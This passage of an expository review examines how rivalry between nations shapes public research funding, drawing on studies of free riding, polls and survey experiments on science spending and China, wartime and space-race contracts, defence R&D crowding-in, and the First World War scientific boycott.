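The estimate depends on how the committees' membership changed over only seven years, despite the thousands of observations, because each committee has the same members for every disease. Those years included the financial crisis and recovery, which could have changed other governments' budgets for unrelated reasons. Using the total budget of the National Institutes of Health in place of the committees gave a similar result. When Kyle and colleagues gave other funders two years to react instead of one, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

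If the United States spends $100 million, the other countries together spend the same, and the United States then adds $10 million, a response of 2% to 3% means that the others cut $2 million to $3 million. Kyle and colleagues therefore estimated that an extra American dollar raises world spending by 70 to 80 cents. With the American share at 59%, as in their data, the same arithmetic gives 79 to 86 cents. If the response also works in reverse, other countries would replace well under a third of any money the American government cut from this research, which is a serious problem for the argument that the United States can leave science to China.

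Other funders may be moving their money to neglected diseases rather than free riding. The Brazilian government spent less on HIV research than on dengue research, even though HIV did far more damage to Brazilians' health, possibly because the Americans were neglecting dengue. In VoxEU, Kyle and colleagues quote an officer of an American charity, the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, who said, "We avoid funding areas that the federal government is funding". If the money goes to another disease, world research as a whole may lose little or nothing.

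In either case, research on these diseases behaves as a strategic substitute, as the public-good theory predicts. This is also the kind of research where one would most expect that result, because American rules require the researchers to make their papers freely available and a country loses nothing if a rival cures malaria first.

### Allies and enemies

Researchers have run such tests on military spending for longer. In "An Economic Theory of Alliances" (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser treated an alliance's defence as a public good and found that larger NATO members tended to spend a larger share of their income on it. Small members could rely on American protection and save money. This makes Denmark's position look less puzzling, since it had a dangerous neighbour but also a powerful ally.

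Countries tend to spend more on their militaries when enemies threaten them. William Nordhaus, John Oneal and Bruce Russett studied 165 countries from 1950 to 2000 in "The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures" (2012). They estimated each country's chance of entering a fatal military dispute and compared it with the country's military budget. A one-percentage-point increase in that chance went with 3% more military spending. In Richardson's equations, a country's reaction to another's spending would be positive between enemies and could be negative between allies.

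A larger military budget doesn't necessarily include more research, because a small country that feels threatened can buy foreign weapons and hire more soldiers. In Brummer's results, threats were associated with more military innovation, while alliances were associated with more innovation in general but not in weapons. This may be because allies share civilian technology and sell each other arms, so each has less need to develop its own weapons. Another possible explanation is that the United States chose allies with strong civilian industries.

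Milner and Solstad's figures allow a rough comparison between conditions in a country's own neighbourhood and conditions in the world as a whole. They measured changes in military spending by each country's neighbours and by the great powers, giving less weight to distant powers. A typical increase in this spending was associated with technology use growing only about 0.2 percentage points a year faster, compared with 1.3 points for a typical fall in world concentration. If governments were mainly reacting to particular rivals, we would expect the neighbours' spending to matter more. But adopting tractors and telephones is an indirect way to respond to a neighbour's new tanks, and the effect on weapons research could be much larger.

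Public research budgets cover both open science and work in which a government wants to keep ahead, so its reactions to other countries' spending on each could partly cancel out. Hammadou, Paty and Savona (2014), in *Strategic interactions in public R&D across European countries*, studied 14 countries between 1994 and 2006 and found that governments' R&D spending was linked to that of countries with similar economies and trade, but not to that of countries nearby. Governments may have been watching their commercial competitors, but similar economies also face the same booms and recessions, which could explain the link too. The study found no sign that the Lisbon strategy, a plan European Union members adopted in 2000 to make Europe the most competitive knowledge economy in the world, had changed what they spent on public research.

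## Surveys and experiments with voters, officials and scientists

In a democracy, a rival's progress might raise research budgets by making voters more willing to pay for science. Pollsters have often asked Americans whether their country should lead the world in science, and less often whether they would pay more for it to do so. Polls are a poor guide to why people hold these views, because someone who worries about China may support science for other reasons. Researchers can test the effect of hearing about a rival by running an experiment in which they choose at random who hears about it. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a difference in their answers comes from the message or from chance.

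### Wanting to lead and wanting to pay

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,111 American adults in October 2025. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 57% thought it very important for the United States to be a world leader in science, up from 52% in 2023. Another 34% thought it somewhat important. Majorities of both Democrats (63%) and Republicans (54%) chose "very important".

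Democrats and Republicans disagreed about whether the United States was falling behind in science. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Democrats who thought it was losing ground to other countries rose from 37% to 65%, while the share of Republicans who thought so fell from 44% to 32%. Scientific progress abroad can hardly explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. Between the two surveys, Trump replaced Biden as president and cut research grants, so the swing probably reflects party loyalty, the cuts or both.

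If fear of falling behind made people value public research, Republicans should have valued it less as their fear subsided. Instead, the share of all Americans who called government investment in research worthwhile rose by six points to 84%, and Kennedy and Kikuchi attribute the rise to Republicans. This is only weak evidence against the rivalry account, because many other things changed in those two years.

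People can want their country to lead in science without wanting a larger research budget. They may think it already leads, that the government spends the money badly, or that companies will do the research. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats thought private investment would bring enough scientific progress even without the government.

People can want their country to lead for reasons that have little to do with a rival. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 Americans, 72% of whom rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about China taking the lead. RAND suggests that many of them mainly wanted to seize the technology's opportunities, an absolute gain.

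*The American Public Supports Bolstering U.S. Competitiveness Through Science* reports polls for AAU, which lobbies for research funding. The polls date from spring 2022, when Congress was negotiating the CHIPS and Science Act. 88% of respondents thought it important for the United States to be the global leader in research and technology, and 80% found it believable that rivals' research spending was a "national crisis". Yet only 46% wanted Congress to increase research funding, as AAU did, while 31% wanted to keep it the same and 11% wanted to cut it. At least four in ten Americans therefore seem to have wanted leadership without favoring a larger budget.

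Research!America (2025), another research lobby, found that 78% of Americans were concerned that China could overtake the United States in science and technology. A year later, Research!America (2026) found that 68% thought Congress should invest more taxpayer dollars in science and technology. That is far above the AAU's 46%, but the AAU gave people the option of keeping funding the same, while Research!America offered only "yes", "no" and "not sure". The White House's proposed cuts may also have increased support.

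Polls about space show more clearly that people can want their country to lead without wanting to spend more on it. About seven in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center (2023) that it was essential for the country to remain a world leader in space. Verasight's *Few Americans prioritize beating China back to the Moon* (2024) reports a survey of 1,000 adults that mentioned the cost. About half thought it important to land astronauts before China, but only about a third of those (17% of all respondents) thought so even if NASA needed more money. The rest (31%) thought it was not worth more spending. Another 42% thought landing first was not very important, and 10% wanted no landing at all.

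In a Morning Consult poll during Biden's presidency, 52% of respondents called China a major threat to American leadership in space research, but space exploration ranked 25th among 26 government priorities.

The original Moon race may not have been much more popular. The New Atlantis argues that the usual story of an enthusiastic public probably overstates support for the space programme, even at its peak. HuffPost cites a 1967 Harris poll in which 60% said they would oppose continuing the programme at its current rate if the Russians were not in space. It takes this as a sign that competition had built support, but some of that 60% must have opposed the programme anyway. If 45% were already against it, for example, competition with the Russians would account for only 15 points.

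People can see another country as a rival and still want to cooperate with it. Hines, in *Public Opinion and China's Space Ambitions*, reports on a survey of 1,482 people in China. Of these, 85% thought a space race with the United States was inevitable and 73% saw American space power as a threat, yet 75% wanted the two countries to explore space together. Hines thinks Chinese leaders could use talk of a race to justify more spending, but says researchers still need experiments to learn how such messages affect people.

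### Experiments that mention a rival

Political consultants often find that mentioning a rival makes voters more willing to spend. Global Strategy Group's *The Next Frontier* (2026) calls China and Russia the most powerful argument for investing in space, and says it greatly increases support even among voters who are sceptical of spending more. According to Third Way's *How to Talk About Clean Energy and China in 2024*, voters were more willing to invest in clean energy when told it would make the United States more competitive with China. Both organisations were looking for persuasive messages, Global Strategy Group with space companies in mind and Third Way for Democrats. In a real budget debate, opponents would answer the message and point out what else the money could buy.

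Rivalry seems to matter more for weapons. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 39% of Americans supported developing weapons that use AI and 48% opposed it, but support rose to 53% if another country was building them (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025). This fits the idea that a rival's weapon makes one's own more valuable, though approving of a weapon is easier than paying for it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, found that Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. But the best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was beneficial in general.

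The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* by GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy. GovAI told all participants that the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on an AI arms race. It then gave some of them one of three short articles, chosen at random. One argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking. Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China.

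The article about staying ahead made little difference. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement by 27%, but the one quoting Hawking had no clear effect, although it gave the same warning about war. The drop may therefore have had more to do with Musk, or with chance, than with the danger of a race. The experiment can't show how people would have answered if nobody had mentioned China, because even those who read no article had just heard about the race. It suggests that repeating the argument for staying ahead has little effect once people know about the rival.

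Comparisons with other countries can make people think less of their own institutions without making them want to spend more. *The Consequences of International Comparisons for Public Support of K–12 Education* describes a national survey experiment about American schools. Researchers asked a random part of the sample two questions about international competitiveness before asking about education. This group rated their local schools lower than other respondents did, but was no more in favor of additional spending.

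They may have concluded that the schools were wasting the money they already had, much as Kratsios argued about American research. But the schooling result may not carry over fully to science, because most people know a local school and pay taxes for it, while few have seen a research laboratory. People also find foreign missiles more frightening than foreign schools.

Foreign aid is closer to science in one respect, because a rival's programme can directly weaken the influence a country gets from its own. Wood, Hoy and Pryke (2020), in *The Effect of Geostrategic Competition on Public Attitudes to Aid*, studied 2,001 Australians in 2019. One group read a measured article about China's growing aid to Pacific islands, which included the fact that Australia still gave over five times as much. A second group read a more alarming article that mentioned possible Chinese military bases, and a third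 read no article.

Readers of either article were less likely to want cuts to Australian aid and more likely to want it focused on the Pacific. The alarming article changed each answer by about 10 percentage points, but its effects were not clearly larger than those of the measured one. Readers were also less likely to want aid to serve Australia's own interests, the opposite of what Wood and colleagues had expected, and more likely to want it mainly to help poor countries. An experiment with 1,147 New Zealanders gave similar results, although there the fall in support for serving the national interest could have been due to chance.

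Wood and colleagues suggest that Australians and New Zealanders saw China as more of a threat to the islanders than to themselves. In a Japanese experiment they cite, learning that China was a rival donor made people less willing to cut aid to governments that violated human rights, mainly because they were concerned about security. The effect of a rival may therefore depend on whether people feel personally threatened.

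For research budgets, the most useful result is that news of a rival reduced support for cutting aid to the Pacific. Wood and colleagues asked about cuts because earlier studies had found that views on cuts were easier to change than views on increases. Congress has recently shown a similar pattern on science, rejecting the deepest cuts without providing much growth. But voters may not see chemistry research as a contest for influence in particular places, as aid to the Pacific is.

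Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which randomly chosen participants hear about a rival's research and all participants then say how large the whole public research budget should be. Kim will study how framing affects support for the CHIPS Act in *When Do Citizens Support Industrial Policy?*, a project listed at Ohio State University for 2026 to 2028. That should come closer, although the Act was not only about science. A better test would tell one group about a Chinese advance, another about the same advance in Germany and a third about neither. Everyone would then divide a fixed budget between research and other uses, so that more money for research would leave less for the rest.

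### The same proposal with a German or a Chinese partner

The experimental evidence is better on whether people will pay for research they would share with a rival. Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel experiments in the United States and China and concluded that worry about unequal gains makes citizens more critical of economic cooperation, especially in the country that is losing its lead. This fits Grieco's argument about relative gains.

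Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, tested whether such concerns affect the funding of science. They showed people a hypothetical proposal to the NSF for American scientists to work with a foreign partner. They randomly chose the partner's country (Germany or China) and the subject (batteries, biotechnology, robotics or environmental science). The research was unclassified and not subject to export controls. Participants could support funding the proposal if it passed peer review, support it only with further conditions, or oppose it.

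The participants were 1,249 people from the American policy community and 7,154 scientists working in the United States. The table shows their answers as percentages.

| | Policy community, Germany | Policy community, China | Scientists, Germany | Scientists, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | 68.2 | 27.6 | 47.5 | 29.7 |
| Fund with conditions | 29.6 | 59.8 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Do not fund | 2.3 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 4.5 |

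Most people who had doubts about a Chinese partner wanted safeguards rather than a refusal to collaborate. Among scientists, the most common condition was that the partner have no military ties, followed by a ban on research that could be used for surveillance.

Officials were warier than the overall figures for the policy community show. Of the 1,249 people, 768 were academics who study international relations, and 34% of these academics supported the Chinese project without conditions, compared with 16% of current and former officials and 18% of think-tank staff.

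The experiment shows that rivalry changes which projects people would approve, but it does not show how much they would spend in total. If the NSF turned down every proposal with a Chinese partner, it could give the money to the next proposals on its list without changing its budget.

The gap was also much the same in every field. In the policy community, 76% supported an environmental project with Germany without conditions and 39% supported one with China, a difference almost as large as the average gap. People seem to have been reacting to China in general. If they had been weighing its possible military gains, they should have minded joint work on robotics much more than on environmental science.

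The gap was similar among scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues and those who had not, so unfamiliarity with Chinese scientists is not a good explanation for it. The gap also appeared among Asian scientists. But Germany is a close ally, so some of the gap may come from trust in Germany rather than distrust of China. A version with a partner in Brazil, for example, would help separate the two.

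The survey also opened by mentioning concerns about foreign influence. This could easily have made people more suspicious of China than of Germany, so the gap might have been smaller without it. Furnas and colleagues argue that the introduction can't explain the gap because everyone read the same one, but that doesn't rule out this effect.

Furnas and colleagues sent 218,195 invitations and received 9,830 completed responses, about 4.5%, before removing ineligible people. The low response rate can't explain the gap among those who answered, because the partner's country was assigned at random, but it makes the size of the gap among all American scientists less certain. The researchers weighted the answers to match the invited scientists by field, citation record and career length, but weighting can't correct for bias if people with strong views on China were more likely to reply.

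The respondents' answers did not decide real grants. Reviewers who have to justify their decisions to colleagues might be more careful to treat the two countries alike. But scientists with stronger citation records were slightly more reluctant to support Chinese partners without conditions, so a panel of senior researchers might be stricter than the average respondent.

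## Natural experiments on what rivalry-driven research produced

Productivity in American business, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by almost 2% a year between 1947 and 1969, when the government was spending heavily on research to compete with the Soviet Union. It grew by only about 1% a year over the next two decades, as federal research shrank relative to the economy (both figures are from Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, *The Returns to Government R&D*). This comparison can't establish whether the arms race and the Moon race made Americans richer, because companies were also expanding their own research and public infrastructure was growing quickly in the earlier period.

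Comparing places that received money with places that did not has a similar problem. NASA wanted the best contractors, and those firms might have grown without its money. Governments also sometimes support industries in trouble, which makes public money look less useful than it is. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes research spending for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. Rivalry provides some good ones, such as the Soviet launch of Sputnik, whose timing was unrelated to the prospects of the electronics industry in Los Angeles.

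### Places that won contracts

During the Second World War, Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies to work on radar, medicines and much else. The contracts came suddenly, and wartime needs determined which technologies the office wanted. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, studied what happened afterwards to the places and technologies that received the money, using data on every invention the office had funded.

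Gross and Sampat found that the contracts had helped create technology clusters across the country, with more new high-tech businesses and more jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently towards the technologies the office had funded. They think the effects persisted because inventors and firms benefit from being near one another, so a place with an early lead attracts more of both.

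Bush's office needed results quickly, so it went to laboratories that were already strong, such as those at MIT. Comparing each place before and after the war accounts for advantages it had in 1940, but not for those that came with the war, such as weapons orders. Many of these places also won military contracts during the Cold War. If the wartime work led to those contracts, they are part of its effect. But in that case some of the lasting growth depended on a new rivalry, so it is weaker evidence of what survives when a rivalry ends.

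For the space race, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, studied manufacturing between 1947 and 1992. To identify which industries in each county were suited to space work before NASA existed, without relying on NASA's choice of contractors, they used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. These reports showed what a country needed to get into space, and a computer compared their wording with that of American patents from before 1958. If a county's electronics patents closely resembled the reports, for example, they classed its electronics industry as well suited to space work.

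Suppose electronics firms grew by 60% after 1958 in counties with closely matching patents and by 20% elsewhere, a gap of 40 percentage points. Counties with such patents might have been doing well anyway, so Kantor and Whalley subtracted the corresponding gap in industries that got little NASA money. If that gap was 10 points, they would credit the space race with the other 30. The actual data in an earlier draft (Kantor and Whalley 2023) covered 86 urban counties and 19 industries. In that draft, the two groups had grown at about the same rate before 1958, which makes the comparison more believable.

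In the American Economic Association interview *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor and Whalley said that employment, output and capital in the space industries of well-suited counties grew by 35% to 50% relative to the rest. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties. The firms hired more people and produced more, but did not become clearly more productive. The effects were not much larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, which suggests that businesses did not need time to learn to use the technology.

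Each dollar that NASA spent raised local output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, puts the usual figure for government spending at 60 to 80 cents. The 30-cent estimate is the least secure of the results, because the 2023 draft put it at $1.60. But the draft compared that with a typical figure of $1.80, so in both versions NASA's spending raised local output no more than ordinary government spending would have.

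The CIA reports may also be less independent of American technology than they seem. If the CIA's analysts judged Soviet rockets by American ones, as some analysts did with Soviet missile defences, the reports would partly reflect what American firms were already good at. Some of the growth after 1958 would then have happened without NASA, and the space race would have done even less for these industries than Kantor and Whalley estimated.

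Wartime research seems to have had much wider effects than the space race, although both involved urgent, applied work. Kantor argues that the Moon programme "cobbled together ideas that were already existing" and sped up their development. Wartime radar and electronics also had many more possible customers than a lunar lander. Bush's office relied heavily on universities, whereas in 1965 universities employed only 1.7% of the people working for NASA or its contractors.

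The contrast is smaller than it looks because the two studies measured different things. Gross and Sampat counted inventions, new firms and jobs, while the disappointing space race results are about productivity and other industries. According to the 2023 draft, inventors in space industries moved towards the counties best suited to space work, and NASA patents there increased more after 1972 than during the race. By the wartime study's measures, those counties might have looked fairly successful.

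### Companies' own research

Public research can crowd out private research if both need the same people. If a country has 10,000 aerospace engineers and the government's projects take another 1,000 of them, companies have 1,000 fewer for their own. Spending may then rise without producing any more research, because employers bid up salaries. But public money can also crowd private research in. A laboratory that a company builds for a missile contract may be useful for designing airliners, and the work may give other firms ideas.

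Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that when a government increased its funding of companies' research in an industry by 10%, companies in that industry increased their own research spending by 5% to 6% the following year, an effect known as crowding in. The evidence came from 26 industries in 26 OECD countries between 1987 and 2009, and from French firms between 1980 and 2015.

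To avoid bias from governments choosing which industries to help, Moretti and colleagues used changes in each country's total defence research budget. The United States, for example, increased its budget after the attacks of 11 September 2001, while Germany went on shrinking its armed forces. Aerospace always gets a large part of the money and textiles almost none. The researchers predicted each industry's funding from the national total and the industry's typical share, and used only the changes in funding that this predicted. If American aerospace companies then increased their own research by more than American textiles or German aerospace would suggest, the defence money was probably the reason.

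A company might also do more research after an attack because it expects to sell more aircraft. In a 2020 version of the paper, Moretti and colleagues tested this by looking at military pay and at purchases other than research. Neither was associated with more private research, so expected orders are probably not the main explanation, though they could not rule them out.

The figure of 5% to 6% describes whole industries. For individual French firms, a 10% increase in public funding raised private research by only 1.2%, or about €0.85 for each public euro. The industry figure may be higher because other firms respond as well. The amount of money it represents also varies widely between industries. In the average OECD industry, companies spend so much more than the government that each public dollar would lead to $6 of private research. In American aerospace in 2002, where the government paid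 for almost half of the research, the same percentages came to about 64 cents per dollar. Since most of the money in an arms race goes to industries like aerospace, the lower figures are a better guide to how much private research it produces.

Public funding in one country was also associated with more private research in the same industry abroad, especially in countries with similar technology. This could mean that knowledge had spread, or that foreign firms were spending more to keep up. Moretti and colleagues found that privately funded research had no such effect abroad, and in some estimates reduced what foreign firms spent. If foreign firms were mainly trying to keep up, they should also have responded to competitors' private research, so the spread of knowledge seems the more likely explanation. In the study of neglected diseases, by contrast, other governments cut their own research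 when the United States spent more.

The countries in the data were mostly friendly to one another, so these results can't show whether a government's research also helped firms in Russia or China. A government that cares about relative gains would want to know that.

Crowding in may not last, either. Fieldhouse and Mertens tracked research capital, the accumulated value of past research minus what has gone out of date. For each dollar that a budget increase added to American defence research capital, companies' own research capital rose by up to 85 cents after about five years, but later fell as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. After an increase in civilian research, companies' research capital rose by at most 20 cents. Moretti and colleagues looked one year ahead, so they would have caught the rise after a defence increase and missed the fall. Companies may expand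 their laboratories while a race brings in contracts and shrink them when it slows.

### Defence and civilian research in the whole economy

To estimate how public research affects national productivity, Fieldhouse and Mertens identified 257 large changes in research appropriations for the Defense and Energy departments, NASA, NIH and the NSF from 1947 to 2019. They counted increases of at least 5% and cuts of at least 2.5%, after inflation, as large. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each change, and set aside 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for medical research in the 2009 recession. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as catching up with Soviet missiles or reducing deaths from cancer.

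They tracked productivity for 15 years after each remaining change, keeping defence and civilian research separate and allowing for earlier trends in productivity, business research and share prices. After an increase in civilian research, productivity changed little for several years and then began to climb. An increase that added 1% to the government's total research capital eventually raised productivity by about 0.2%. Some of this gain came indirectly, because states and cities also built more schools and roads. Without that part, the gain was about 0.11%.

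This is a very high return, because the government's research capital is worth only about 6% of GDP. In an economy with a GDP of $100, adding 1% to that capital costs 6 cents and adds 11 cents to output every year. Fieldhouse and Mertens put the annual return at between 140% and 210%, depending on the version of the calculation, before subtracting about 16 percentage points for research that goes out of date. They cite an estimate of 55% for the return to society from companies' own research. Their preferred figure implies that a dollar of civilian research eventually adds about $7.40 to GDP, with later gains discounted at 7% a year, which is close to the £8 per pound that Britain's science department estimated.

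Returns this high are somewhat suspect because they imply that governments passed up enormous gains for 70 years. The estimate relies on the big budget changes of the late 1950s and early 1960s, and is much less certain without them. It also assumes that hospitals, schools and government offices gain as much from research as businesses do. Even if the true return were half as large, it would still be far above the roughly 12% that the Congressional Budget Office estimates for roads and other infrastructure.

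For defence research, the equivalent estimates ranged from −0.13% to 0.20%, compared with 0.11% for civilian research. When Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated the two kinds together, the margin of error for defence included both no gain and a gain as large as the civilian one, so the results do not show that defence research is worthless. Its effect is also hard to isolate because increases in defence research tend to coincide with other spending. For each dollar these increases added to defence research capital, the stock of military equipment rose by up to $1.88 and civilian research capital by up to 93 cents.

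Moretti and colleagues found small productivity gains from defence research. In the 2020 version of their paper, they estimated that the one-third rise in American defence research spending between 2001 and 2004 added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. An effect that small would be almost impossible to see in national figures, so their findings don't really conflict with those of Fieldhouse and Mertens. The timing may also be consistent, since in Fieldhouse and Mertens's main estimates productivity was higher between two and eight years after an increase in defence research, before the gain disappeared.

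The difference between civilian and defence research may come from the kind of work each funds. Up to 32 cents of each extra dollar of civilian research spending goes to basic research, which others can use in many ways, while up to 66 cents of each extra defence research dollar goes to development, much of it presumably on particular weapons. Secrecy probably matters too, since companies can't use results they never see. But secrecy can't explain why the space race did so little for other industries, because NASA was a civilian agency that wanted businesses to use its inventions.

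How long a funding increase lasts also depends on the type of work. Extra civilian funding runs out after ten to twelve years, mostly because development spending falls, while spending on basic research stays higher. After a defence increase, spending on basic research, applied research and development eventually falls back. The civilian pattern resembles what happened after Sputnik, when the NSF kept most of its increase and NASA did not.

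These estimates show the same boom and bust that hit American physicists and NIH's grant applicants. After an increase in civilian funding, the number of researchers rises by up to 0.5% between three and eight years after Congress provides the money, then returns to its old level and eventually falls below it. The number of new doctorates in science and engineering peaks after about ten years, so many of the new graduates are looking for work as the extra jobs disappear.

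### Two answers about NASA

Fieldhouse and Mertens also repeated their estimates using only changes in NASA's budget. Productivity again rose by about 0.2%, though after a longer delay. Kantor and Whalley, however, studied NASA contracts and found no gain in productivity.

Part of the explanation is that Kantor and Whalley compared places with each other. Suppose that work on spacecraft computers led to better chips that raised productivity by 2% in every county. The space counties would have gained nothing relative to the others, so the comparison would show no effect. A study of the whole economy would include the 2%. Kantor and Whalley acknowledge in their 2023 draft that their method misses benefits outside manufacturing and abroad, as well as any that came from NASA's own laboratories or from universities.

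The national estimate has the opposite weakness. It can capture benefits that spread everywhere, but it can also include effects that research did not cause. NASA's budget had only one enormous rise and fall, so the estimate for NASA alone depends heavily on a single episode, the Moon race. American productivity growth slowed in the years after the budget fell, and economists still disagree about why. Fieldhouse and Mertens controlled for many possible causes, but controls cannot make up for having only one such episode to study.

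Kantor and Whalley give good reason to doubt that Apollo's contractors made their neighbours more productive. The programme's effect on the whole country's productivity is much less certain, and the national estimate is a reason to keep that question open. Neither study estimates the value of reaching the Moon first, and Whalley argues that people should judge the programme mainly by that value.

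### Who chooses the topic

The US Air Force has provided a cleaner test of how a military sponsor should fund research. It awards contracts to small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Officials traditionally specified what they wanted, sometimes very narrowly. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* gives the example of a call to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 the Air Force also began holding open competitions, in which firms could propose their own technologies.

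*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that narrowly won an Air Force award with firms that narrowly lost in the same competition. If the Air Force ranks the applicants and funds the top ten, the tenth and eleventh are probably much alike. If the winners and losers in many such pairs later differ on average, the award is the likely cause. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

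Firms that won open awards later received more venture capital and more patents than firms that just missed winning one. They also won more defence contracts outside the small-business programme, a sign that the military was adopting their technology. Narrowly specified awards had no positive effect on new technology, but they tied firms more closely to the programme. The open awards helped the wider economy and also gave the Air Force technology it could use, so it did not have to choose between the two.

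Open competitions also attract different firms, including less established ones, which could explain some of the difference, but Howell and colleagues present evidence that openness itself matters too. A bigger limitation is the short follow-up, since the data in a 2022 version of their paper ended in 2019, only a year after the open competitions began. Venture capital shows what investors hope for, which may be quite different from a technology's eventual effect on productivity. The method is also most informative about firms near the cut-off, and the strongest applicants might have succeeded without an award.

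Both types of award came from the same armed service during the same contest with China and Russia, so the presence of a rival can't explain the difference in results. The difference suggests that a military sponsor can get wider benefits by letting researchers propose the work, as the Navy did with university scientists after 1945. Open competitions would not work for everything, though, because a government that needs an engine to fit a particular missile has to specify it.

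### Separating the rivalry from the money

None of these studies isolates the effect of rivalry itself. Most use war or rivalry as a source of changes in spending, then measure what the spending did. To learn whether the motive matters, researchers would need to compare similar research with similar budgets, some funded because of a rival and some for another reason.

Fieldhouse and Mertens have the best material for such a comparison, because they recorded why Congress made each of their 257 funding changes. They sorted the changes only by whether Congress was responding to the state of the economy. Someone could re-sort them to separate responses to a rival from responses to disease or the cost of energy, and compare the results. There might be too few independent cases, since many of the increases after Sputnik were responses to the same event.

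Their estimates with and without NASA are a rough version of this test. Productivity rose by about as much after changes in NASA's budget as after changes in the rest of civilian research, which gives no sign that a race makes research less valuable. But this split separates rivalry-driven research from other research poorly, because many of NASA's later budgets had little to do with the Soviet Union, and the NSF, which gained a great deal from Sputnik, is counted with the rest of civilian research.

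Rivalry could also affect research in ways unrelated to the budget. Engineers may work harder if they think they are defending their country, an idea that Kantor and Whalley mention in their draft. Officials may classify results they would otherwise have published, or order a product before anyone has finished developing it. All of these would appear in the estimates as effects of the money. A government that spent the same amount without a rival might therefore get less urgency and more openness, and it's hard to say which would matter more.

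The value of rivalry-driven research also depends on what the government would otherwise have done with the money. Even a modest return is a gain if the money would have gone to something less useful. If it comes out of civilian research, the country may give up a return of well over 100% a year for one that nobody has measured. In the past, the United States did not usually face this trade-off, because its civilian research tended to grow after increases in defence research. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) report in *The Social Returns to Public R&D* that when governments cut spending to reduce deficits in recent decades, most of the research cuts fell on defence.

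The White House's 2027 budget request would reverse that pattern by spending more on defence research and about $18 billion less on civilian research. At $7.40 of GDP for each dollar, one year of those cuts would eventually cost the economy over $130 billion. That estimate is rough because it applies a postwar average to an unusually large cut. To make up for the loss, the additional weapons research would have to bring economic gains that these studies have not found, or enough security to be worth it.

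## Evidence on secrecy, blocked exchange and the choice of subjects

Rivalry can slow science even as it raises research budgets. Governments and scientists who distrust a rival may stop exchanging results with it, keep their own results secret, or turn to subjects that suit military sponsors. Some of the harm falls on scientists who received none of the extra money, so a study of what the money achieved could easily miss it.

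### The break in scientific contact after 1914

The best evidence on blocked exchange comes from the First World War, which split most of the world's leading scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. Scientists in Germany had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the date stamps in Harvard's library to work out how long foreign journals took to arrive. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the war and about 500 days in 1917. After the war, Allied scientists kept their former enemies out of most international conferences, in a boycott that formally ended in 1926.

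After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Scientists probably did not know about this newer work. If they had read it but refused to cite it out of patriotism, citations to the enemy's pre-war work should have fallen in the same way, and they did not.

Iaria and colleagues measured the damage by comparing fields that had depended on the enemy's best research with fields that had not. American biochemists had relied heavily on work from the Central countries, while American biologists had relied mostly on American work. After 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than if they had kept pace with the biologists. Their chance of writing a paper worthy of a Nobel nomination, already tiny, fell to almost nothing. Scientists in the dependent fields also introduced fewer new terms that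 later appeared in patents, such as "magnetron", the name of a device that later greatly improved radar.

Losing access to the top 1% of research did about twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3%. A government that allows routine exchange but blocks the most important results would therefore lose much of the benefit.

The war disrupted science in many other ways, but the result holds when chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, are excluded. A similar break appears within the United States, where there was no fighting. It is less clear whether losing contact with enemies mattered more than losing contact with allies. Scientists who had relied on allies' best research seemed to suffer about half as much as those who had relied on enemies' best research, but the difference could be due to chance. The affected scientists had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott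 ended. Lost contact may do lasting harm, or something else may have been holding these fields back.

### Scientists with ties to China

Today's tensions are much milder, and new journal articles are available instantly. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran until 2022. Also in 2018, NIH began asking universities about researchers who had not disclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the known NIH cases involved 214 scientists, and about 90% of them concerned China.

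Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared about 35,000 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China to about 78,000 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. After 2018 the first group published 2.1% fewer papers than expected from the comparison group's record, and received 10.1% fewer citations. The gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and Chinese partners.

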